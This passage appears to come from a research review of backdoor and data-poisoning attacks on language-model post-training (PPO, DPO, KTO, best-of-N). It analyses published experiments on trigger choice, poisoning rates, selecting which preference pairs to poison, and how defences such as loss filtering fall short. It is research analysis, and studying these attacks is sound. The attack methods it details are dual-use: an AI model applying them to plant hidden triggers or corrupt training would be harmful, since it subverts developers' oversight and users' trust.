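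The exact solution from the start of this report helps explain why each poison depends on the other. In PPO the fine-tuned model is both the starting policy and the reference model, so a backdoor planted there affects both the responses the policy samples and the behaviour the penalty pulls it back towards. These PPO runs used β = 0.3. At that value, if the reference model complies with 90% of triggered requests and a clean reward model scores refusal two points above compliance, the ideal policy complies about 1% of the time, and the backdoor is gone. If the reward model scores the two equally, compliance stays at 90%. If the reference model is clean and complies 0.1% of the time, the reward model would have to score compliance 2.1 points above refusal for the ideal policy to comply half the time.

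A corrupted judge's preferences therefore need to change less if the starting policy already has a backdoor with the same trigger. The judge only has to stop preferring refusals, rather than reverse its ranking. Tong and colleagues' poisoned safety classifier, which passed unsafe text as safe when it contained the trigger, looked poorly suited to planting a new backdoor, but it might be quite effective at preserving an existing one.

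Using the same trigger in both stages matters. One test on Llama-3 8B used different triggers for fine-tuning and the reward model, with 1% of the refusals and 3% of the pairs poisoned. After PPO, the fine-tuning trigger had no measurable effect on the scores and the reward-model trigger had almost none. The lower poisoning rate on the pairs may be part of the reason, but the result is what one would expect if neither poison works by itself.

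The researchers interpret these results as a sign that clean training "deactivates" a fine-tuned backdoor without removing it, but their two-stage PPO runs can't establish that. In the runs where the backdoor survived, the reward model was poisoned from the first step, so there was no clean training to suppress it. Their three-stage experiment, which ran DPO between fine-tuning and PPO, is a better test, and its results are evidence against their interpretation. Clean DPO largely suppressed the fine-tuned backdoor, and PPO with a 5% poisoned reward model did not bring it back. When the DPO pairs were poisoned, the backdoor lasted through PPO with the same reward model. So running DPO before PPO can carry a backdoor forward, as the sampling argument suggested, provided that the DPO data is poisoned.

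One of the two remaining disagreements with Rando and Tramèr is whether a poisoned reward model can succeed after clean fine-tuning. They say it can, but *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* found that it fails. Different starting policies are a likely cause. Rando and Tramèr fine-tuned on the chosen answers in Anthropic's data, many of which are conversational replies, while the later study trained its models on thousands of flat refusals. A model trained on those refusals should rarely write a harmful answer for PPO to reinforce. If this explains the disagreement, the later result is the better guide to current assistants, which also get heavy refusal training. The later study's newer models and different tests could also have contributed.

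The two studies also got different results from fine-tuning alone. Rando and Tramèr got no general backdoor from thousands of poisoned examples, while the later study got over 90% success from 90 examples. The quality of the poison probably explains much of the difference. The later study's fine-tuning examples were explicit harmful answers, and its test requests came from the same collection as the poisoned ones. Rando and Tramèr only swapped the labels on existing pairs, and in many of those the "harmful" answer isn't harmful. One poisoned pair that the later study prints for its reward model ranks one evasive reply, "Wow, this is a very serious question!", above another. A judge that can only choose between existing answers would produce many poisoned pairs like this.

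A corrupted judge could still affect both stages, though. If a developer fine-tunes on the answers the judge preferred and then trains the reward model on the same verdicts, the judge poisons both datasets with the same trigger.

### When the policy already does what the attacker wants

Any policy writes some answers that are longer than others, whereas a policy that refuses firmly almost never writes burglary instructions. In *RLHFPoison*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2023) chose longer answers as the planted behaviour, reasoning that companies charge by the token. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on clean instructions, poisoned only the harmlessness labels that trained the reward model, and then ran PPO.

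The attack reversed 5% of the preference labels, always on pairs where the rejected answer was the longer one. When these pairs were chosen at random, the final policy wrote a longer answer than a clean policy on 57.1% of prompts. A second method filtered out the reversals that would hurt safety most, then chose the pairs with the biggest difference in length. This raised the figure to 73.1%, and the average answer grew from 63 tokens to 86. Neither method worked at a 1% poisoning rate, and the second method needed at least 3%.

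This reward-model attack reached the policy without any help from the fine-tuning data, which suggests that the behaviour's starting frequency matters a lot. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment with exclamation marks, and their measure of how often these appear in the policy's answers rose from 1.7% for the clean model to 76.3%.

They also tried a trigger in the prompt, reversing labels only on questions containing the word "How". The table shows the results on test prompts with the trigger.

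| Poison | Reward model prefers the longer answer | Average length of the policy's answers | Policy's answer longer than the clean policy's |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 65 tokens | – |
| 5%, random | 58.6% | 67 tokens | 45.9% |
| 5%, selected | 64.8% | 81 tokens | 70.2% |

Little of the random poison's effect on the reward model reached the policy. It shifted the reward model's preferences by 26 percentage points but lengthened the policy's answers by only two tokens. The selected poison shifted the reward model's preferences only six points further, but it made the policy's answers 16 tokens longer than the clean model's. As in Rando and Tramèr's experiments, the policy seems to respond sharply once the reward model's preferences have shifted past some point.

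Checking the reward model does not reliably show where that point is. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the poisoned data (without the "How" trigger) for one, two and three epochs. The one trained for one epoch had the strongest preference for long answers, but the policy trained on it wrote the shortest answers. Longer PPO training strengthened the attack, which agrees with Rando and Tramèr's two-epoch result.

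Wang and colleagues gained from selecting which examples to poison, whereas Rando and Tramèr found little benefit, and Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that PPO weakens carefully chosen poison. One difference is that Wang and colleagues selected examples using token counts, which are exact. Rando and Tramèr's oracle ranked conversations by harmfulness using a reward model that was right on about three pairs in four, so its picks were less precise.

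The "How" backdoor also affected prompts without the trigger, so a common word is hard to hide as a trigger even though it is easy to plant. On those prompts, the policy trained on selected poison wrote longer answers than the clean policy 54.4% of the time, and its average answer length rose by about nine tokens.

### Response-side features and best-of-N training

Length and exclamation marks are features of the answer, so a reward model that overrates them acts like a judge with a response-side trigger. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tested a more specific feature, favourable or unfavourable mentions of a chosen company, organisation or group. They used three rounds of best-of-N training instead of PPO. In each round, the policy wrote 32 answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and the researchers fine-tuned the policy on the winners.

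The attacker added new pairs instead of reversing old ones. Most of these pairs ranked an answer that mentioned the target, such as Coca-Cola, above the originally rejected answer. Others taught the reward model to give lower scores to mentions with the wrong sentiment. Without these, it rewarded any mention of the target, regardless of sentiment. The poisoned pairs made up 1% of a large set of Reddit comparisons and 4.6% of Anthropic's helpfulness pairs. Some of the poisoned data also went into the fine-tuning sets, where it made up 5.1% and 2.3% respectively. The reward model had 3 billion parameters and the policy 11 billion, both from the Flan-T5 family.

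The reward models kept their accuracy on clean pairs, and preferred the poisoned answers to the originally preferred ones in 80% to 95% of cases on average, depending on the dataset and sentiment. Baumgärtner and colleagues call a policy successfully poisoned if the planted mentions increase over the rounds and appear in at least 10% of its top-ranked answers. By that standard, 18 of 24 attacks succeeded. In ten of the twelve attacks that planted praise, nearly every answer praised the target after three rounds, even when the prompt was unrelated to the target. Planting criticism was harder, and five of those attacks ended with criticism of the target in 3% of answers or fewer.

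This would not work as a hidden backdoor, because anyone using the policy would notice it. But the study does measure how much of the planted preference has to be in place before the policy amplifies it. In all but one of the successful attacks, the reward model preferred the poisoned answers at least 82.8% of the time. Attacks always succeeded when the fine-tuned policy already mentioned the target, with the intended sentiment, in more than 5.3% of its answers. At that frequency, a group of 32 samples has a more than 80% chance of containing such a mention, so best-of-N training can find one for most prompts. PPO with one sample per prompt would find far fewer.

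Baumgärtner and colleagues conclude that an attacker who can poison only the reward model will probably need a target that the clean policy mentions more than 5.3% of the time. Their data don't quite support that, because the success of attacks with targets above that rate doesn't mean that attacks below it must fail, and all 24 attacks also poisoned the fine-tuning data. Wang and colleagues' exclamation marks may be a counterexample, since the clean model hardly used them, though it is unclear how often the policy used them just before PPO began.

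Baumgärtner and colleagues also had a clean reward model re-rank the answers of the poisoned policies. The clean model rarely picked answers that mentioned the target until most of the available answers did. This was only a simulation, because they did not train the policy on the clean model's choices, but the result agrees with the effect of clean PPO in *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*. They suggest that developers take their fine-tuning data and their reward-model data from separate sources. A developer who has the same judge choose the answers for both datasets would lose that protection.

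## Experiments with poisoned preference pairs and DPO

Three groups have poisoned preference pairs, trained policies on them with DPO or a similar loss, and measured how much of the poisoned behavior appears in the policies' outputs. All three corrupted the training data rather than a judge, and none ran PPO for comparison. The next section covers the DPO experiments of Pathmanathan and colleagues, which reuse Rando and Tramèr's data, with the other direct comparisons.

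### One attack on 22 models

In *POISONBENCH*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested 22 open models with between half a billion and 32 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each model on the chosen answers from a clean preference dataset, then ran one epoch of DPO on that dataset with a small share of the pairs poisoned. The policy was clean before DPO, so any backdoor had to come from the preference pairs.

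The researchers used two kinds of attack, with four targets each. In content injection, the planted behaviour is mentioning Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the chosen answer to include the target, and they added an ordinary question, "What do you think?", to the end of the prompt as the trigger. They did this to 3% of Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness pairs, or about 4,800 of 160,800.

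The other attack, alignment deterioration, makes answers worse on one dimension (helpfulness, truthfulness, honesty or instruction-following) by swapping the labels on existing pairs. The researchers poisoned 3,098 pairs, 5% of the UltraFeedback dataset, and chose pairs where the swap would not look suspicious. In the helpfulness version, the answers marked "chosen" after the swap averaged 2.43 for helpfulness and the rejected answers averaged 4.34, but their overall scores differed by only 0.2 points. This attack is closer to what a corrupted judge could do because it needs no new text, although a judge couldn't select its pairs this way.

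Fu and colleagues measure the success of content injection as the percentage of triggered answers that mention the target, minus the percentage for a model trained the same way on clean data. For alignment deterioration, they score the answers with a separate reward model and report by how many points the trigger lowers the score. Their stealth score is 100 minus the change that the poison causes in the same quantity when the trigger is absent. Most models scored above 98. Llama-2-13B was an exception because the Starbucks attack raised its rate of mentioning Starbucks without the trigger by about 16 points.

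Content injection worked much better on some models than on others. Averaged over the four targets, the trigger raised the rate of target mentions by 0.7 percentage points for Yi-1.5-9B and 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14B, with a median increase across models of about 21 points. The table shows results for content injection and the helpfulness attack in three model families.

| Model | Mentions added by the trigger (average of four targets) | Helpfulness points lost under the trigger |
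|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 8.0 | 35.7 |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 29.2 | 43.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 3B | 15.7 | 48.4 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 31.0 | 49.6 |
| Qwen-2.5 14B | 78.3 | 53.1 |
| Qwen-2.5 32B | 54.0 | 55.8 |
| Yi-1.5 6B | 2.3 | 38.0 |
| Yi-1.5 9B | 0.7 | 49.4 |
| Llama-2 7B | 66.9 | 39.2 |
| Llama-2 13B | 12.0 | 46.5 |

Fu and colleagues correctly conclude that size alone does not protect a model. Larger models look steadily more vulnerable on helpfulness, but mostly because their clean scores are higher. The clean 0.5B Qwen-2.5 model scores about 46 and the clean 14B model about 65, while every Qwen-2.5 model up to 14B scores between 10 and 15 with the trigger.

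They also suggest that an attack's success may depend on how often a clean model already mentions the target, but their counts don't support this. Clean models mentioned Starbucks in at most 3 of 8,552 test answers and Trump in 18 to 38, yet the two attacks did about equally well averaged over all 22 models (34 and 31 points). Clean models' mentions of Tesla fell between those counts, but the Tesla attack did worst, at 16 points. The earlier analysis of DPO's gradient would predict this lack of a clear relationship.

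Part of the unevenness is probably chance. With the immigration target, the trigger added 64 points for Llama-3-8B and less than one point for its close relative Llama-3.1-8B, and Fu and colleagues give only one figure for each combination. *Pick Your Poison* (2026) reports fine-tuning attacks on Llama-3-8B in which success ranged from 3% to 80% depending on which poisoned examples the researchers drew, with the model, trigger, target behaviour and number of poisoned examples held fixed.

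### Triggers, doses and losses

Trigger choice mattered more than any other setting that Fu and colleagues varied within the DPO stage. They repeated the Tesla attack with eight triggers. For Llama-3-8B, "What do you think?" raised the rate of Tesla mentions by 5.6 percentage points, while "SUDO" raised it by 96.6. For Qwen-1.5-14B, the increases were 64.8 and 99.4 points. Phrases unrelated to the conversation worked best. "Please" barely worked on either model, probably because it also appears in many clean prompts, which teach the model to ignore the word. The benchmark's default trigger therefore makes DPO look harder to backdoor than it is, and a trigger that is hard to spot in a prompt may also be hard to plant.

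To study the dose, Fu and colleagues varied the poisoning rate from 0.01% to 5% and fitted a line to the logarithm of the number of mentions. For Llama-3-8B and Tesla, the result was

$$\ln f = 143.37\,r - 7.41$$

where $f$ is the share of triggered answers that mention Tesla and $r$ is the poisoning rate as a fraction. With no poison, the formula gives 0.06%, which matches the clean model. Each extra percentage point of poison multiplies the mentions by about 4.2.

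Under this equation, small amounts of poison appear to change behaviour only slightly, although Fu and colleagues take it to mean that even a minimal amount can change behaviour substantially. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, mentions rise from 0.06% of answers to 0.12%, and at 1% they rise to 0.25%. They reach 4.5% only at a rate of 3%. The corrupted judge in the earlier example, which produced an effective poisoning rate of 0.8%, would have raised them to about 0.2%.

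For Llama-3-8B and Trump, the fitted line predicts mentions in 189% of answers at a 3% poisoning rate, so the real curve must flatten. But the early part of the curve agrees with the exact solution if each poisoned pair adds about the same amount to the reward that DPO implies. The behaviour would then stay rare for a while and become common quite suddenly, as Rando and Tramèr's backdoor did under PPO.

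A DPO backdoor can also respond to triggers that were never in the poisoned data. Fu and colleagues added a line giving the current year to every training prompt, using 2022 or 2023 for clean pairs and 2024 or 2025 for poisoned pairs. They then tested the models on other years as well. Llama-3-8B's helpfulness was about 63 for 2020 and 2021, about 27 for the two poisoned years, 28 for 2026 and 32 for 2027. Qwen-1.5-14B showed the same pattern, with almost no increase in helpfulness after 2025. The models had evidently learned a trigger something like "2024 or later".

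Rewording the trigger made it much less effective. Six paraphrases of "What do you think?" lowered Llama-3-8B's helpfulness by 2 to 19 points, compared with 48 for the original. Fu and colleagues regard the year experiment as a proof of concept for deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well in training and differently once deployed. That is a generous interpretation, because the training data directly paired certain years with bad answers.

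They also compared DPO with four other losses on Llama-2-7B, using label swaps. Attack success, averaged over helpfulness and harmlessness, was 30.0 for DPO and between 27.6 and 28.6 for three of the alternatives. One of these, rDPO, corrects for an assumed share of false labels, but the correction is meant for random mistakes, and a backdoor's false labels are systematic. The fourth, IPO, had the lowest attack success, at 22.7. IPO trains the gap between the two answers towards a fixed size, whereas DPO keeps widening it, and Fu and colleagues think this reduces overfitting. But IPO also had the worst stealth score for helpfulness, 78.6, which means the poisoned model had changed by about 21 points even without the trigger. All five losses train on stored pairs, so the comparison doesn't cover methods that sample new answers.

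Moving the poison to the supervised fine-tuning stage made far more difference than changing the loss. When Fu and colleagues ran the content-injection attack at that stage, average success rose from 3.6 to 86.4 for Phi-2, from 42.5 to 95.3 for Llama-3-8B, and from 81.9 to 96.7 for Qwen-1.5-14B. Supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the poisoned text itself, while DPO can train a model to rank that text first without making the model likely to write it.

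### Ranking an answer first without writing it

An appendix to *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* measures this gap. The researchers ran one epoch of DPO, with 10% of the pairs poisoned, on two public models, Pythia-2.8B and Qwen2.5-7B, that had already had supervised fine-tuning on Anthropic's data. The trigger was again the topic of AI. In each poisoned pair, the chosen answer included the unsolicited negative opinion, and the rejected answer gave similar information without it.

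The experiments measured two things before and after DPO. The first was the share of poisoned training pairs in which the model assigned a higher probability to the chosen answer than to the rejected one. The second was the attack success rate, the share of answers to new prompts about AI in which the model volunteered a negative opinion.

| Model | Ranks the poisoned answer higher, before → after | Writes the negative opinion, before → after |
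|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 6.5% → 98.7% | 1% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.3% → 99.6% | 1% → 7% |

Both models learned the poisoned ranking almost perfectly, but Qwen2.5-7B rarely produced the poisoned answer. The researchers tentatively suggest that this is because DPO optimizes a relative preference and does not directly raise that answer's likelihood.

In an invented example, the natural logarithm of the neutral answer's probability is −150 before training, and that of the negative answer is −160. (Values this low are normal because any particular long answer is extremely unlikely.) The neutral answer is therefore about 22,000 times more likely than the negative one. After DPO, the neutral answer is at −200 and the negative one at −165, so the negative answer is now far more likely than the neutral one. With β at 0.1, the loss on the pair has fallen from 0.69 to about 0.01, which leaves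 training almost nothing to correct. Yet the negative answer is about 150 times less likely than it was before training. When the model writes an answer, it samples from all the texts it might produce, and the pair doesn't directly constrain the probabilities of the others.

The preferred answer's falling probability in this example is likelihood displacement, which Razin and colleagues found mainly in pairs of similar answers. The BenchDoor pairs differ mostly in one opinion, so they seem likely to show the same effect, although the researchers don't report whether the chosen answers became more or less likely overall. In *DPO-Shift*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) modified DPO to raise the probability of chosen answers, but found that a higher probability came with a smaller margin over the rejected ones.

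A simpler explanation, which the BenchDoor experiment can't rule out, is that some of the gap between the rankings and the attack success rates comes from memorization. The models ranked pairs they had trained on, while the attack success rates were measured on new prompts. Ranking held-out pairs would have separated the two explanations. The trigger itself was probably not too hard to recognize, because a related attack with AI as the trigger, on a sentiment-classification task, reached at least 99.67% with supervised fine-tuning on similar or slightly smaller models. Each of these results comes from a single training run.

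The gap is not a fixed property of DPO either. In Fu and colleagues' Tesla experiment, the trigger "SUDO" produced the planted mention in nearly every answer. *DPOison-VL* (2026) reports a DPO attack on Qwen3-VL-2B, a small model that takes images as well as text. The model gave the attacker's chosen answer in 79.8% of tests on one task and 66.5% on another. At an 8% poisoning rate, the effect persisted through five epochs of training. Both attacks planted something short and specific, a name or a fixed answer. An unprompted opinion can take many forms, and DPO may need more varied examples to make all of them likely.

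The share of answer pairs that a DPO policy ranks correctly is one of the easiest things for a developer to log during training, but it can make a backdoor look complete when the backdoor rarely shows in use.

### Poison from ordinary user feedback

Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied an attacker with even less control, an ordinary user who can only type prompts and click thumbs up or thumbs down. Like a corrupted judge, this attacker can rate answers but can't write them. To avoid waiting for the model to produce a planted answer by chance, the attacker prompts it to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, then rewards the false one. Qwen 2.5-7B gave the false statement about 47% of the time, compared with the 0.1% chance assumed in the earlier illustration of PPO. The same method could help an attacker who has planted a trigger in a judge,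 if they also supplied some of the training prompts.

The tests contained no trigger, though. The researchers removed the random-choice instruction and asked plain questions to see whether the model now treated, for example, an invented animal called a wag as real. The experiment shows how easily feedback can change what a model asserts, but not that a hidden signal passes from a judge to a policy. If anything, the result is a problem for an attacker who wants a secret backdoor, because a preference reinforced under one odd instruction carried over to prompts without it.

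Most of the experiments used KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization), a relative of DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad and needs no pairs. The researchers trained Zephyr-7B on 2,000 examples, of which 200 were poisoned. On two-option questions about the invented animals, the model picked the false statement 5% of the time before training and 51% to 65% after it, depending on the prompt. On open questions about invented animals or false news, the model still answered from what it had known before training, even with up to 5,000 examples and up to 40% poison. With 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, 16% of its answers repeated the false claims. Insecure code was easier to plant and appeared in 60% of open-ended solutions after only 200 poisoned examples. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the model already knew how to write such code and only had to learn to prefer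 it, whereas the invented animal contradicted what it had learned.

They also varied the amounts of clean and poisoned feedback separately, which Fu and colleagues did not. With false financial news, success on two-option questions depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and 100 of them still produced a 73% success rate when mixed with 10,000 clean ones. The untrained model already chose the false headline 34% of the time, so the gain was about 39 points. In Rando and Tramèr's experiments with PPO, the poisoning rate seemed to matter more than the number of triggered prompts, but their evidence for that was weak. If the number of poisoned examples matters most under DPO-like losses, adding clean data to a poisoned dataset would help less than the lower poisoning rate suggests.

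Hillel and colleagues repeated the invented-animal experiment with DPO, using the same data and keeping the settings as similar as possible. They report a rate of 11% on two-option questions and 5% on open ones, though their wording leaves it unclear whether 11% is the final rate or the increase. They call the effect comparable to KTO's, but on two-option questions it was far below KTO's 51% to 65% and only slightly above the 5% baseline. DPO can spread the poison, but this run is better evidence that it resists poisoning than that it is vulnerable. DPO and KTO need different kinds of data, so the same 200 poisoned examples may not give them equally strong signals.

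These DPO results and the PPO results in the previous section do not show which method is easier to backdoor, because the two studies also differed in other ways. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, poisoning 5% of the pairs had almost no effect on a policy that started from clean fine-tuning. Fu and colleagues also started with clean models, and poisoning 3% of the pairs was enough to plant a backdoor through DPO in many of them. But the PPO study only swapped labels on harmlessness pairs, and its starting policies had trained on thousands of refusals, while Fu and colleagues inserted newly written answers about harmless subjects. The gap between the studies could come from the trigger, the behaviour or the starting model. In Fu and colleagues' own tests, changing only the trigger moved the result for one model from 5.6 to 96.6. To attribute the gap to the training method,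 researchers would have to give both methods the same poisoned pairs and the same starting policy, and count the planted behaviour in the same way.

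## Experiments that compare DPO and PPO directly

Two groups of researchers have run both DPO and PPO on poisoned versions of the same preference data. The first was Pathmanathan and colleagues, in a June 2024 preprint. Its abstract makes the best-known claim on this subject, that an attacker must poison at least 4% of the data to plant a backdoor through PPO but only 0.5% through DPO. The conference version, *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to DPO?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025), repeats the claim. Other papers now treat it as settled. The survey *Recent Advances in Attack and Defense Approaches of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that DPO is more susceptible than PPO across a range of models, and *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* credits the preprint with establishing this.

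The two percentages come from different attacks. Pathmanathan and colleagues got the 0.5% figure by using a clean copy of the policy to choose which pairs to poison. The PPO figure comes from Rando and Tramèr, who mostly poisoned random pairs. When Pathmanathan and colleagues poisoned random pairs under DPO, they also needed 4% to 5%. They acknowledge in their discussion that DPO showed no additional vulnerability to random poisoning.

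### The attack and the two ways of scoring it

The experiments used three open models (Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B) and the Anthropic harmlessness pairs. The researchers trained with LoRA, which freezes a model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones. They set β to 0.1 in most runs and reported results after two to five epochs of DPO. They used the same attack as Rando and Tramèr, adding the trigger to the end of a prompt and swapping the labels on its two answers.

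They scored each policy on 200 test prompts in two ways. The first is the poison score, the gap between a clean reward model's ratings of the answers with and without the trigger. A score near zero means the trigger has almost no effect on those ratings. The second is GPT-4's harmfulness rating of the triggered answers, where 1 means the model declined, 3 means it went along with the request without producing anything glaringly inappropriate, and 5 means it did everything the user asked.

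The GPT-4 rating is an absolute score, so it needs a baseline. When only 0.1% of the pairs were poisoned at random, the clean-reward score barely changed, and Llama 2's answers had an average GPT-4 rating of 2.3 after five epochs. An average of 3.4 is therefore about one point worse than the rating of an almost clean model, but well below what a model that obeys every triggered request would get.

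For selected poisoning, the researchers poisoned the pairs in which a clean DPO policy favored the honest answer by the largest margin. The table shows results after five epochs, and each column heading gives the poisoning rate.

| Model and measure | Random 0.5% | Random 1% | Random 4% | Random 5% | Selected 0.5% | Selected 1% | Selected 4% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, clean reward | 0.08 | 0.36 | 3.02 | 4.26 | 2.46 | 2.95 | 5.55 |
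| Mistral, clean reward | 0.14 | 0.58 | 3.01 | 3.57 | 1.62 | 4.57 | 6.22 |
| Gemma, clean reward | −0.12 | 1.8 | 5.25 | 6.27 | 2.49 | 5.0 | 5.98 |
| Llama 2, GPT-4 rating | 2.26 | 2.2 | 3.43 | 2.93 | 3.42 | 3.46 | 4.24 |

The claim that 0.5% selected poison is as effective as 4% random poison holds in one row, the GPT-4 ratings for Llama 2, where the ratings are 3.42 and 3.43. On the clean-reward score, selected poison at 0.5% had about 81% of the effect of random poison at 4% for Llama 2, 54% for Mistral and 47% for Gemma. The detailed tables give GPT-4 ratings only for Llama 2, so the claim can't be checked on that measure for Mistral or Gemma.

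A claim about 1% poison would have been better supported. At that rate, selected poison was roughly as effective as random poison at 4% for Llama 2 and Gemma, and clearly more effective for Mistral. Selection therefore cut the amount of poison needed by a factor of about four across the three models. The eightfold saving in the abstract depends on the most favourable model and evaluator.

Even the close match for Llama 2 is partly luck. Random poison at 5% did half a point worse than random poison at 4% on the GPT-4 rating, but better on the clean-reward score. Each figure seems to come from a single training run, and differences of half a point probably mean little. Selected poison also had a negligible effect at 0.1% of the pairs (about 43), a fifth of the 0.5% dose. It scored 0.54 on Llama 2 and 0.08 on Mistral, no better overall than random choice.

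The selection effect is still large. At a 0.5% poisoning rate, selected poison produced a clear backdoor in all three models, while random poison had no effect on any of them.

### Random poison under both methods

The claim about PPO has weaker support. Pathmanathan and colleagues give the PPO threshold as "at least 4%" in their abstract, 3–4% in the introduction and 4–5% in the results. Rando and Tramèr put it at about 5% for a broad backdoor, and at 3% with longer training or a single topic. In their paper, 4% is the rate at which the reward model's accuracy on triggered pairs falls to about 30%, before any PPO. Attacks through a reward model can also work below 4%. Baumgärtner and colleagues steered policies with poison that made up 1% of one preference dataset, along with some poisoned fine-tuning data.

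The amount of training also differs. Rando and Tramèr's 5% threshold is for one epoch of PPO, while the 0.5% result for DPO is after five epochs. After two epochs of DPO, the same poison scored 0.78 on Llama 2, about a third of its final score.

Pathmanathan and colleagues ran PPO themselves once, in an appendix. They poisoned a random 10% of the preference pairs and set β to 0.1 for both methods. They trained the reward model for one epoch and ran PPO for another, so they gave DPO two epochs to account for its implicit reward learning. They report that the two methods performed similarly, based on two plots of clean-reward scores.

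This is the only place where the paper tests both methods with the same poison, and it is a poor test of which one needs less. A rate of 10% is twice the threshold for PPO, so both backdoors should be well established by then, which could hide a difference between the methods at lower rates. Finding out whether one method passes on a backdoor at a lower rate would have required runs between about 1% and 5%, where the effect is just appearing. Using the same value of β also doesn't guarantee the same penalty in both methods.

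Their DPO experiments with random poison tested 1% and 4% but nothing in between. Llama 2 and Mistral scored below 0.6 at 1% and about 3 at 4%, so the backdoor appears somewhere in that range, and "about 4 to 5%" is an upper estimate. Gemma already scored 1.8 at 1%. DPO may need only 2% random poison, which would make it somewhat easier to poison than PPO. But with two epochs of training, the fairest match for one epoch each of reward modelling and PPO, Llama 2 scored only 0.41 at 4% and 2.12 at 5%. This jump is almost exactly where Rando and Tramèr found their threshold on the same model.

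### Why selection works for DPO

Only the claimed gap between selected and random poison holds up, and Pathmanathan and colleagues tried to find out what makes a pair worth poisoning. Their ranking uses only how confidently the clean policy orders the two answers. They also tried ranking pairs by gradient, the direction in which each pair pushes the weights. They averaged the gradients of all the pairs and chose the pairs that pushed hardest in the average direction. This did better than random choice but worse than the confidence ranking.

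Combining confidence scores with gradients didn't help. The combined method took the 5% of pairs with the highest confidence scores and used gradients to narrow them down. For Mistral after five epochs, the set narrowed to 1% scored 2.82, against 4.57 for the top 1% by confidence alone. At 0.5%, the scores were 0.55 and 1.62. The top of the ranking might also have been repetitive, with too many pairs about the same kind of harm. Sorting the prompts into 3 or 10 groups by meaning and drawing evenly from each made almost no difference (4.32 and 4.35 at a rate of 1%).

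The crudest method worked best, which fits the way DPO's loss weighs each pair. In tests of defences, removing the 10% of training pairs with the lowest loss from a dataset with 5% poison caught about 60% of the selected poison, but did not catch random poison efficiently. Low loss means that the model had learned those pairs thoroughly, as one would expect if selected pairs teach the planted rule especially clearly.

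The filter would not have protected the developer, because about 2% of the dataset would still consist of selected poisoned pairs. Half that rate was enough to give Mistral a strong backdoor, although the pairs that escape the filter may be less effective.

Rando and Tramèr gained little from using a similar selection to attack reward models. Pathmanathan and colleagues attribute this to PPO's two stages of learning, but they did not test this explanation, and there are at least three others.

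The DPO attack selected pairs using a clean policy with the same base model, data and training method as the victim. This makes it a white-box attack, one where the attacker can see inside the target. The influential pairs were specific to each model. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%, or about 47 of 212 pairs, where two random sets would share about one. Llama 2 shared almost none with either. An attacker who ranks pairs with the wrong model might therefore do no better than picking them at random. Pathmanathan and colleagues suggest that a similar open model could stand in for a closed one, but they measured only the overlap and did not run that attack.

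Another possible explanation is that the two studies ranked pairs with different kinds of model, and even two DPO policies disagree a great deal about which pairs matter. Neither group ran a simple experiment that would separate the explanations, which is to poison the pairs that a DPO policy selects, then train a reward model and then a PPO policy on the result. If the backdoor appeared at 0.5%, the selection method would explain the earlier failure. If it didn't, the two-stage explanation would be much more plausible.

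The last explanation is that there are effective ways to choose which labels to reverse for PPO, but attackers have hardly looked for them. Wang and colleagues ran PPO in full and found that reversing selected labels was more effective than reversing random ones at making the model give longer answers. *SAFER* (2025) studies the features that reward models use to judge safety and uses them to choose which labels to reverse. At reversal rates from 0.5% to 5%, it reports more effective and more targeted damage than other selection methods, but it does not cover triggers. Yang and colleagues designed algorithms that choose which labels to reverse for a given target policy and tested them on synthetic data and the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, but their analysis is for DPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues leave an efficient selection method for PPO to future work.

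Methods for selecting poisoned examples are also improving. *Pick Your Poison*, a September 2026 study of supervised fine-tuning, trained a model on a few hundred trial runs to rank whole sets of poisoned examples. Choosing sets with this model raised attack success by an average of 30 percentage points over the best methods that score examples one at a time.

### Epochs and β

More training strengthened the DPO backdoor only when there was enough poison. For Llama 2 with 4% random poison, the clean-reward score rose from 0.41 after two epochs to 1.67 after three and about 3 after four and five. With 4% selected poison, the score was already 5.42 after two epochs and changed little after that. With 0.5% random poison, no model scored above 0.35 at any point.

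Rando and Tramèr suspected that in PPO the poisoning rate matters more than the number of triggered prompts the policy sees, and the same tables allow a rough test of this idea. The model sees about 8,500 poisoned pairs in either five epochs at 4% or four epochs at 5%. The higher rate came out ahead on all three models, with both random and selected poison. With random poison, the margins were 0.59 for Llama 2, 0.06 for Mistral and 0.60 for Gemma. But the GPT-4 ratings for Llama 2 favour the lower rate, and the margins are no larger than the noise elsewhere in the tables, so this is only weak evidence for the idea.

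Pathmanathan and colleagues found that lowering β also made the attack stronger on Llama 2 with 4% and 5% of the pairs poisoned, though they show this result only as plotted curves. The direction of the effect agrees with the exact solution.

A developer who uses DPO with β = 0.1 has thus chosen a setting that suits both ordinary training and an attacker. Raising β would protect the policy only by making it learn less from every pair, including the clean ones. No one has repeated the β experiment with PPO on poisoned data, so the measurements can't show whether changing β affects the two methods equally.

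### A backdoor that covers every topic

Rando and Tramèr credited PPO with making their backdoor universal, but they had not tried DPO. Pathmanathan and colleagues used DPO with the same dataset and label swaps, and they describe the resulting backdoors as universal. The trigger brought out harmful answers about privacy, violent crime and non-violent crime.

If that is right, a backdoor can generalize without a separate reward model and without the policy sampling its own answers. Training on comparisons between chosen and rejected answers may be enough. In Anthropic's data, the chosen answer in a poisoned pair is often an evasive remark. A model could learn very little from that remark alone, because it is recognizable as the harmful answer only when compared with the milder reply.

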